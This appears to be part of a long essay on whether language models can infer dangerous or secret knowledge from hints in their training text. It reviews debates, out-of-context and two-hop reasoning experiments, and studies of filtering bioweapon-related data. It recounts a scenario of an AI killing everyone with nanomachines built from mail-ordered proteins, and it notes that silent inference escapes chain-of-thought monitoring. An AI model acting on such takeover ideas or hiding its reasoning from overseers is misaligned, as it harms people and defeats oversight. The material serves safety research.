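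Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he says relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis. But an engineer has to choose one design, and a list that includes the right one doesn't help much if millions of others on it fit the data equally well.

Existing software has not shown that the apple claim is true either. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a program that had rediscovered physical laws from measurements. One participant pointed out that the experimenters had told the program to look for conserved quantities, in a setting they had chosen because it contained them. Another participant, apparently Yudkowsky, agreed that the result did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

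### What predicting text rewards

A language model's training data describes much of what people have seen and measured. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the writers. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author might have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what comes next. With large primes, factoring is vastly harder than multiplying. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what happened, while the model tries to predict it.

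Yudkowsky credits a short version of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In Sutskever's view, a model that learns to predict text also learns to predict the real-world processes that produced the text. Suppose shipping forms list the volume of each halvite bell and then its weight. A model can predict the weight on a new form if it has worked out halvite's density, but not if it has only memorised old forms. Training therefore rewards working out the density, even if no form mentions it.

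Rewarding a model for doing something doesn't mean it will learn to do it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. In the replies to his essay, one reader who defended the argument granted that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system can reach. Also, if nothing in the earlier literature bears on a measurement in a paper's results section, the best a predictor can do is spread its probability over the plausible values.

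"It only predicts the next word" is still not a good argument that models cannot reason, because it describes what training rewards and leaves open what the model computes to make its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people, at some level of description, are also predicting their next sensation.

In 2021, before he wrote the essay on prediction, Yudkowsky doubted that text-trained models would get very far in science. He discussed which abilities science requires in a series of online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought that systems might become very good at science without becoming dangerous in other ways. Yudkowsky replied that science is harder than proving theorems, partly because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and often devising experiments to distinguish between them. He agreed that a system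 that only analyses observations it had no part in producing would lack an important part of this. A model that learns from a fixed corpus is in that position, because it has only the measurements people chose to make and publish and can't obtain a new one to settle a question.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, then a leading language model. Yudkowsky thought that a model could argue competently with an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, yet be unable to do science. Ngo considered a forecast in which developers train a model on scientific papers until it gives credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, and said that one step seemed "quite magical" to him. Yudkowsky did not rule it out, but he expected that such a model would have learned something much deeper than how to remix sentences.

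Ngo also predicted that mathematics, like the board game Go, would not need very deep thought. Yudkowsky agreed that it was probably shallower than science, but noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Results such as the proof of Erdős problem 728 suggest that Ngo was right to expect progress in mathematics, though they do not show how deeply the models reason. They are also weak evidence about engineering, since a proof needs no new measurements.

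### Missing evidence, long calculations and untested answers

People who disagree about how far reasoning can go often have different obstacles in mind. The simplest obstacle is missing evidence. For the halvite hinge, the range from ten thousand to a million bends covers nearly seven doublings, so identifying the right doubling would take less than three bits of information. If no text supplies that information, even a reader with unlimited intelligence and computing power can't work it out, though someone with a hinge could eventually get it by testing.

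In other cases the evidence is all there, but the calculation would take too long. A number determines its prime factors, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them if the number has thousands of digits and the primes are large. Quantum chemistry has the same problem. Physicists have known the basic equation since 1926, and in principle it determines how almost any molecule behaves. But a direct calculation has to keep track of how all the electrons depend on one another. In a simplified model where each of n electrons can be in one of two states, the full description needs 2^n numbers. That is about 10^15 numbers for 50 electrons, and about 10^90 for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

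Chemists get useful answers anyway by using approximations. A superhuman chemist might find much better ones, and nobody has proved that no shortcut exists for the molecules an engineer cares about. So an infeasible calculation is a less permanent obstacle than missing evidence, because a new idea may make the calculation feasible.

Chaotic systems are harder to get around, since small errors in them grow exponentially. Suppose that a temperature forecast starts with an error of e₀ and that the error doubles every day. After t days it is

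e(t) = e₀ × 2^t

If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, an initial error of 0.001 degrees grows to about one degree after ten days. Measuring the starting temperature a thousand times more accurately gains only ten more days. A forecast for day 100 would need an initial error of about 2^−100 degrees, which no thermometer could achieve. Predicting a chaotic system that far ahead therefore requires evidence that nobody has, as well as a longer calculation. Some useful predictions are still possible, such as that July will be warmer than January.

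Finally, even a valid derivation may need a test, because its assumptions may be wrong. A reasoner might calculate the pitch of a new halvite bell by assuming the metal is uniform, but the real bell might have a bubble in it. Long derivations are especially vulnerable to such errors. If a design depends on 50 independent assumptions and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If each has a 99.9% chance, the total rises to about 95%. A better reasoner could therefore need far fewer tests, if the text contains enough evidence to justify that confidence.

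### Objections from computational science and nanotechnology

In another 2023 post, "Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons", titotal argues from his own field that computation can't simply replace experiments. A material's band gap helps determine how it conducts electricity. Researchers can't solve the exact equations for a realistic material, so they approximate, and the common approximations can be far off. They know this because others have measured the band gaps of real materials. Without those measurements, a reasoner would find it much harder to tell which approximation to trust.

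One reply is that sceptics have been wrong about such problems before. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized supercomputers. He remarks that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes on ordinary hardware. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo draws a similar lesson from chess and other grand challenges, which were solved by systems much less general than people had expected.

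AlphaFold is good evidence that a shortcut can exist where the direct calculation looks hopeless. But to learn that shortcut, it needed training on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. The example supports Yudkowsky on computing power and titotal on data.

They also disagree about nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate how little a superintelligence would need from the outside world. In the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, an AI orders custom proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds machines from diamond-like material, and the machines kill everyone. A reader comment on the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traces an earlier version back about ten years. Yudkowsky describes the scenario as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could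 do, and he bases it on theoretical work about which such machines are physically possible.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal's investigation of the scenario, looks at what experimenters have built. For the practical side, titotal consulted Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who has worked on mechanosynthesis, the construction of molecules by mechanically moving atoms into place. Theory in this field is far ahead of experiment. A design can be physically possible even if nobody can tell from it which steps would produce it, and some of those steps may depend on surfaces and reactions that nobody has measured.

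Yudkowsky could fairly answer that slow progress by a few human laboratories tells us little about a vastly more intelligent designer, but that is not evidence that the missing steps can be inferred from the literature. In his conversations with Ngo, he described nanotechnology as a field where real tests are expensive, simulation requires an impossible amount of computation, and there are too few samples for existing kinds of AI to learn from. He thinks a deeper kind of reasoning would overcome this. The scenario assumes such reasoning but does not show that it would be enough.

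### Thinkism and the limits of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made a broader objection in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence, however great, could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific literature. Scientists need data from experiments to form the right hypothesis, and experiments on living things take time. For example, researchers testing whether a drug slows ageing have to wait for their subjects to age.

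Kelly is right wherever the literature lacks the evidence, but he can't know in advance how often that is. Swanson, for example, needed only published papers to arrive at his hypothesis about fish oil. A better thinker would also choose better experiments and learn more from each, so it could need fewer experiments than humans have. This second point applies only to a model that can send instructions to a laboratory, not to one that can only read.

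In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when other things limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, laws and habits slow people down, and some things are physically impossible.

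Even so, Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because over time it could find ways around many of the obstacles, for instance by inventing faster experiments and better instruments. Kelly might reply that this still relies on experiments, and Amodei would agree, since the AI systems he describes direct laboratory work as well as reading about it. His forecast is about what AI could do for science as a whole, not what a model could deduce from a corpus. On that narrower question, his remarks about particle physics are closer to Kelly's view.

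### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, offers the most direct challenge to the idea that a model could infer dangerous secrets. She was responding to Anthropic's classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company built the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories, and that it was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), published in Wired, examines whether the plan would work. Khlaaf called it security theatre. As the AI Now Institute summarises her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

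The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, so it isn't an answer to her. A classifier could sort them perfectly even if the model had nothing dangerous to reveal.

Her premise that a model is only as good as its training data is true if it means that a model can't extract more information about the world than its sources contain. If the value of a secret number has no effect on the probability of any document in the corpus, a model trained on that corpus can only guess the number. But the premise is false if it means that a model can give only answers that some document already states, as the density of halvite shows.

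Khlaaf's conclusion therefore also requires that the public documents do not imply the secrets. This is probably true of some secrets and false of others. Morland pieced together the main ideas of the hydrogen bomb, but the results of test explosions may be impossible to infer from public text. Even if public documents do imply a secret, existing models may be too weak to find it, and Khlaaf would then be right in practice until models became strong enough.

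Her premise that Claude's training data contains no secrets is also likely but unproven. Even if she is right on both counts, the classifier could have some use, since it might stop a model from helping someone find and organise public information.

### Questions of logic and questions of fact

Logic can settle some of these disputes without an experiment. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses can't favour one of them, and a reasoner can list a theory without having a reason to believe it. It is a logical mistake to think that a perfect mind could deduce everything from a few observations, or that a model can produce only what somebody has already written. Yudkowsky does not make the first mistake. Khlaaf's argument, in AI Now's short version, comes close to the second unless she means that today's models can infer little.

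The rest depends on the technology. The information needed to settle a design choice may be scattered through the literature, or nobody may have recorded it. A calculation that looks impossible may have a shortcut, as protein folding did. A design inferred from text may work on the first attempt or fail for a reason nobody had considered. General arguments about intelligence can't settle these questions, and success in one field is only modest evidence about another.

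Researchers can test fairly cleanly how close real language models come to the perfect reader. They can train a model on documents that together contain enough evidence to identify an invented fact. If the model then gets the fact wrong, the error was not due to a lack of evidence.

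## Can a model infer a fact from hints scattered across its training text?

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could piece together hints scattered across its training text without writing out any reasoning. They worried that data filtering leaves such hints behind, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. Their experiments used harmless facts about cities, coins and arithmetic.

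They call the ability *inductive* out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws one conclusion from many observations.

### The set-up

A program uses a hidden fact, z, to generate a set of training documents, D. Every document depends on z, but none states it. The researchers then take a trained model and train it further on D, which is called fine-tuning. A second program uses z to generate a set of test questions, Q. These look different from the training documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The test prompt contains nothing from D.

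For example, z could be the density of halvite, 6 kilograms per litre. D could be a thousand shipping forms, each with the volume and weight of one bell. A question in Q might be whether a halvite spoon would float on mercury. To answer, the model must have worked out the density of halvite from the forms, and it must know the density of mercury from its earlier training. If the researchers asked only for the weight on another form, a correct answer might show only that the model had learned to fill in forms.

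Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks on this plan:

| Task | Hidden fact | What one training document shows | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS came up heads | Is KLS more or less likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f(x) is x ÷ 3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | What is the definition of f? |
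| Mixture of functions | Every output comes from either x − 1 or 3x | Inputs −26, −96 and 93 give −78, −288 and 279 | Which functions could have produced the outputs? |
| Parity learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

In most of the tasks, a meaningless label such as "City 50337" signals that there is something to learn about, but the mixture task has no such label. Parity learning is hard for a different reason. One document gives no information about any single variable, so the model has to combine several documents. For example, if A + B + C is odd and A + B is even, C must be 1.

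### Finding a city from its distances

A few distances are enough to locate a place. Suppose that an unknown town on a flat map is 13 km from a town at (0, 0) and 15 km from a town at (14, 0). Its coordinates x and y must then satisfy

x² + y² = 169

(x − 14)² + y² = 225

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 196 − 28x = 56, so x = 5. Then y² = 169 − 25 = 144, so y is 12 or −12. If the unknown town is also 5 km from a town at (0, 12), y must be 12, because (5, −12) is more than 24 km from that town.

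The same method works on a globe. One document in the experiment gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the city must be about 3,100 km from the point opposite Sydney, in the Atlantic south of the Azores. Another document gives the city's distance from Santiago as 11,800 km. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so each clue places the city somewhere in a ring about 500 km wide. The two rings overlap in a long band from southern Iceland across Britain and France to Sardinia. A third document giving a distance of 6,500 km from Nairobi would leave little more than northern France and Belgium, where Paris is easily the largest city.

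The models had far more evidence than this, because the researchers compared each unknown city with 500 known ones. The typical random error in one distance is about 115 km. If the errors are independent and the known cities lie in all directions, the typical error in position falls to about 115 × √(2 ÷ 500) ≈ 7 km north to south, and the same east to west. A reader who made full use of these distances could tell Paris from any other large city, so lack of evidence can't explain a wrong answer.

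### What GPT-3.5 worked out

For the city task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned 10 copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 training points each. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 points per city. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden city it was paired with, so that a model couldn't identify City 50337 simply from a short distance to Versailles.

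The models learned to predict distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. They also chose a typical local food over four foods from nearby countries with a probability of 57%, although the training documents contained only distances and compass directions.

A model that had learned nothing about City 50337 might still answer "Paris" because Paris is famous, so the researchers compared the scores with baselines. For open-ended questions, the baseline was how often a model gave the target answer when asked about a different label. With 19 hidden functions, for example, a model that picked valid definitions at random would be right 1 time in 19. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the original model's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat these baselines in all five tasks, though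 sometimes not by much.

In the functions task, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition for most of the simple functions, and it could often find the input that produced a given output. It also did well with rarer functions such as x + 883, so it had probably not just memorised a few common examples. But it struggled with functions such as 3x + 2, which both multiply and add. In the parity task, it assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable. It did worst in the mixture task, where its scores were low but still above the baseline.

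The coin task shows how much data a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% accuracy, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The GPT-3.5 models all favored the answer 80%, whichever coin they were trained on. But they favored it more strongly after training on the 80% coin, and the researchers could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 models correctly. The weights therefore contained the information, even though asking a model directly would often have produced the wrong answer.

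### Training on the clues or putting them in the prompt

The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents in its prompt, without fine-tuning it or letting it write out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models combined the clues during training. If the original model can't identify the city from 200 clues in its prompt, a fine-tuned one probably doesn't identify it by recalling individual clues when asked.

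This result doesn't show that training is generally a better way to learn from evidence, because fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 relevant examples and the researchers chose tasks that would demonstrate learning from training. They did not establish how well a model would do if it could write out its reasoning about the clues in the prompt.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, leaving out the functions task because of its cost, and GPT-4 did better on all four. With cities, GPT-4 was also better at the training task, with an average error of about 180 km. With coins, parity and mixtures of functions, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered the new questions better, so its advantage was in using what it had learned. But the two models may differ in design and tuning as well as size. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 only on parity, where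 the version with 8 billion weights was better than the one with 70 billion at stating the hidden values directly.

### Wrong answers despite enough evidence

When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models took it for Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The researchers chose five famous cities for the main experiment to avoid this problem, so the 56% probably overstates how well the models would do with an arbitrary place. A model with this bias toward well-known answers might also get a technical secret wrong, for example by choosing a common alloy for a device when an unusual one would be right.

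Other failures are harder to explain. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, and tended to answer x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They also exaggerated the coins' biases, giving a probability of over 90% to an outcome that came up 80% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to infer facts from scattered hints in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of the limits of models in 2026.

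### Learning behaviour and inferring its cause

In later experiments, models also drew conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a 2026 paper, recounts several of these experiments. After training on examples of insecure code, a model could state that the code it wrote was insecure. Another model, trained to answer with 19th-century names for birds, behaved more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. The second result shows a risk in filtering a corpus one topic at a time, because text about one topic can change what a model does on others.

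*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a different kind of inference called abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to its most plausible explanation. For example, someone sees a wet lawn and infers that it rained. In the experiments, the model learned the possible explanations in training and had to pick one when given the evidence.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

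After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no replies. It did not identify the other two chatbots in this way, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in seven rounds to use more words that begin with vowels. A GPT-4o model already trained on the descriptions reached 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but less often later. Training on a description of a behaviour seems to have made it easier to learn. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one chatbot and only the larger model showed the effect.

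### Combining two separate facts

Inferring the density of halvite in the museum example depends on just two documents, which makes it a different problem from identifying a city from 5,000 clues. The closest experiments use *two-hop* questions, like the earlier one about the Nobel Prize and Taylor Swift's birth year, where the answer to one question is needed to answer the next. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a model answers such a question without writing down the intermediate step.

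A model may have memorised the answer from a page that mentions both Swift and the laureate. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoids the problem by using made-up facts.

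The researchers made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then asked the models two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

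The models could recall the individual facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They usually got it right if they could first write the intermediate step, that Russ is married to Hay.

Two changes to the experiment gave better results. Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions without written reasoning when both facts were in the same training document or both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers trained it on the statement that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had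 combined them without error.

This fits the food question in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, where the models inferred the location of City 50337 from the new documents but already knew from earlier training what people eat in France. By contrast, a model that learned the two halvite facts from two obscure documents would be in the same position as the models that failed completely in Balesni and colleagues' experiment.

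### Why the second step is hard

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each working on the output of the one before. To answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps, it has to find the intermediate name in an early layer and use it to look up the answer in a later one. Balesni and colleagues suspected that models learn to produce "Hay" as an answer in a form that can't start another lookup. Training the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into the later ones didn't help.

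Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a similar explanation in a small model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model could use a fact as the second step only if its training had included other questions that used that fact as the second step. In terms of the earlier example, it could work out where Russ's spouse was born if its training had included another question that used Hay's birthplace as the second step, such as where Tim's boss was born, but not if its training had only stated Hay's birthplace by itself.

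The reason seems to be that the early layers could look up a fact by themselves during training, so the later layers only had to pass on the result and never learned to do the lookup. When the researchers ran the data through the same layers twice, the model could combine facts in all of their tests. This gap in training would also help to explain why real facts worked better than invented ones for Balesni and colleagues. A widely discussed fact, such as who created Scala, has probably appeared in many questions and arguments, so a model has had more practice using it than it has had with an obscure technical detail.

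Researchers disagree about how general this account is. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues from tests on fairly small models that their internal processing doesn't follow a neat sequence of steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes tests with simple relations, such as judging whether a < c after learning in training that a < b and b < c. The models mostly did better than chance, but they were not consistent.

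Most of these experiments relied on fine-tuning or tiny models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion weights that learned from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the others. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that irrelevant statements in a prompt can reduce models to guessing. In both studies the facts were in the prompt, which should make the task easier than recalling them from training.

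The failures of 2024 do not establish a permanent limit on what large models can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a method that trains a model's internal steps directly brought its two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning. Evans recommends recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update on earlier work.

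Silent inference can also go wrong by connecting unrelated things. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in five language models, the same mechanism produces correct inferences when two concepts are causally related and false ones when they are not. For example, if every halvite bell in the corpus came from a coastal town, a model might conclude that halvite has to cool in sea air. A user who didn't already know the secret would have trouble telling this from a correct inference.

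### Why written reasoning changes the picture

A model that can write before it answers can do the two steps one at a time instead of in a single pass. If asked for the density of halvite, it could write down the weight of the museum's bell, then the volume, and then divide. Its later layers then don't have to perform a lookup they never learned.

Treutlein and colleagues did not allow written reasoning because they wanted to know what a model can do without it. Their scores therefore don't measure how much the same models could have inferred using every available method. Developers now train their leading models to reason at length in writing, so failures at two-hop reasoning without writing are much less reassuring about these models.

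Written reasoning works only if the model recalls both facts and identifies them as relevant. Recall is harder if each fact appeared in only one document. The model may also have learned a fact in only one direction. Earlier experiments found that models trained on statements like "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. For example, a model might correctly state that a certain bell is made of halvite but fail to mention the bell when asked about halvite.

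Developers can read a model's chain of thought and perhaps stop a dangerous inference while it is under way. They have no such record when a model combines the clues during training. This is part of why Treutlein and colleagues were concerned about silent inference, even though it was unreliable in their tests. Reading a chain of thought is still only a partial safeguard, because it doesn't always show what led the model to its answer.

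### From hidden cities to technical secrets

The tasks in these experiments are all much easier than reconstructing a secret technology. Their answers are simple, such as a city, a number or a short formula. A technical design may consist of dozens of choices that depend on one another, and none of the studies tested whether a model can infer several connected facts when each is uncertain.

The hints were also numerous and clean. Nearly every document in the city task was about one of the five hidden cities, and the random errors were small and unbiased. In a real corpus, the two documents about a halvite bell would be among billions of unrelated ones, some of which might be wrong. Treutlein and colleagues did not investigate how few hints would be enough. They think such mixed data could make inference harder, but that its greater variety might help.

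The models had also already been trained on text about the correct answers. Paris had appeared thousands of times in GPT-3.5's training text before the model was trained on any distances, so it only had to match a new label to a known city. The foundry's secret might be a casting method that no document describes. A model would then have to work out the method itself, and identifying Paris is weak evidence that it could.

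None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to remove explicit statements of a fact from a large model's corpus before its main training, leave only a few realistic hints, and let the trained model reason in writing. Experiments that filter the corpus from the start come closer, but they usually measure how much knowledge the filtering removes rather than which hints the model could use to recover it.

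## If dangerous material is removed from the training text, does the knowledge come back?

Since 2025, several research groups have filtered a whole subject out of a corpus, trained models from scratch on the rest, and tested what the models knew about the missing subject. These experiments are closer to what a worried developer would do than the ones with invented cities and spouses, because the missing facts are real and the models were trained only on filtered text.

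Removed knowledge can come back without any inference. After unlearning, a model may still hold a fact in its weights, and a little further training can recover it. A user can also retrain the model on the missing material or paste it into the prompt. The model has inferred the fact only if it worked the fact out from the remaining training text. Most published experiments measure recall, retraining and prompting, so they provide only indirect evidence about inference.

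### How a filter decides what to delete

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in detail. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train a model that knew little about biological threats. They worked with *proxy* knowledge, which is biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to the dangerous kind.

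To build a list of suspicious terms, the researchers had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, then dropped those that were just as common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178. A program then searched about 410 million web documents for them. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to raise suspicion and went straight into the corpus.

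A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then checked the suspicious documents. It estimated the probability that a passage contained proxy knowledge and deleted a document if any part scored above roughly 1%. With a cutoff of 50%, the filter would have removed less than 1% of the main corpus. Building and running the whole filtering system took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

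The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter deleted every suspicious document without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. The weak filter did the same to the main corpus but applied the classifier to the higher-quality text used at the end of training, where it removed 5% of the documents.

Both filters made many mistakes. The deleted documents included an article on oil prices that mentioned Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The researchers accepted such losses because they preferred deleting too much to too little.

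The opposite mistake, missing a relevant document, matters more for safety. In tests, the word list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, most of which were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. Suppose each page about halvite has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. If 10,000 pages give its melting point, about 200 will remain, and the model will probably learn it. If only three pages give it, the filter has about a 94% chance (0.98³) of catching all three. The filter will therefore work much better on obscure facts than on well-known ones.

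### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure proxy knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a second version in which a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side.

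| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

A model that guesses would score 25% on either version of the proxy test. The last column averages four standard tests of knowledge, comprehension and common sense, and filtering hardly changed it. The weakly filtered model did slightly better, perhaps because the researchers replaced some of the deleted documents with harmless scientific ones.

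The filtered models did no better than guessing when the program scored each answer separately, but scored about 10 points above chance when they could compare the options. They may have used clues in the wording that the researchers hadn't removed. They may also have known enough ordinary biology to rule out some wrong answers, which would be a modest kind of inference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

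Another result suggests caution about the proxy scores. When the researchers added deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to confuse the model further, the scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and better at exploiting the test.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful documents and trained models from scratch without them. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities.

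An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives scores of 33.7% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 30.8% for the one trained on filtered text. If guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, so filtering removed a third of an already small advantage over guessing. The filtered model still beat guessing either because the filter missed relevant text or because the model could answer some questions from related knowledge that the developers had chosen to keep.

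O'Brien has said that his and Anthropic's positive results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results, and has called for more public research.

### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Deleting whole documents can discard a long biology article because of one medical paragraph, and can miss a medical tip in a travel diary.

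To find medical tokens, they used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable theme such as drug research. They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring words so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". Running this tool on an entire corpus would take too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier read the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

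Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing the marked tokens. In the first, the model could read the tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaced them. The first method keeps sentences coherent, but it may let the model infer something about medicine from context. Rathi and Radford cite the city experiment by Treutlein and colleagues as one reason for this concern.

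For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. After token filtering with the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health in ordinary language, some of them began repeating themselves or gave fluent but false answers.

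When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model had trouble telling the two kinds of request apart. Filtering could make a model harder to control if the model knows too little about a subject to recognise a question it should refuse.

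### Does a larger model fill the gap?

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as they increased the size of the model and the amount of training. If models reconstruct missing knowledge from related subjects, we might instead expect larger models to do it better and so to suffer less from filtering.

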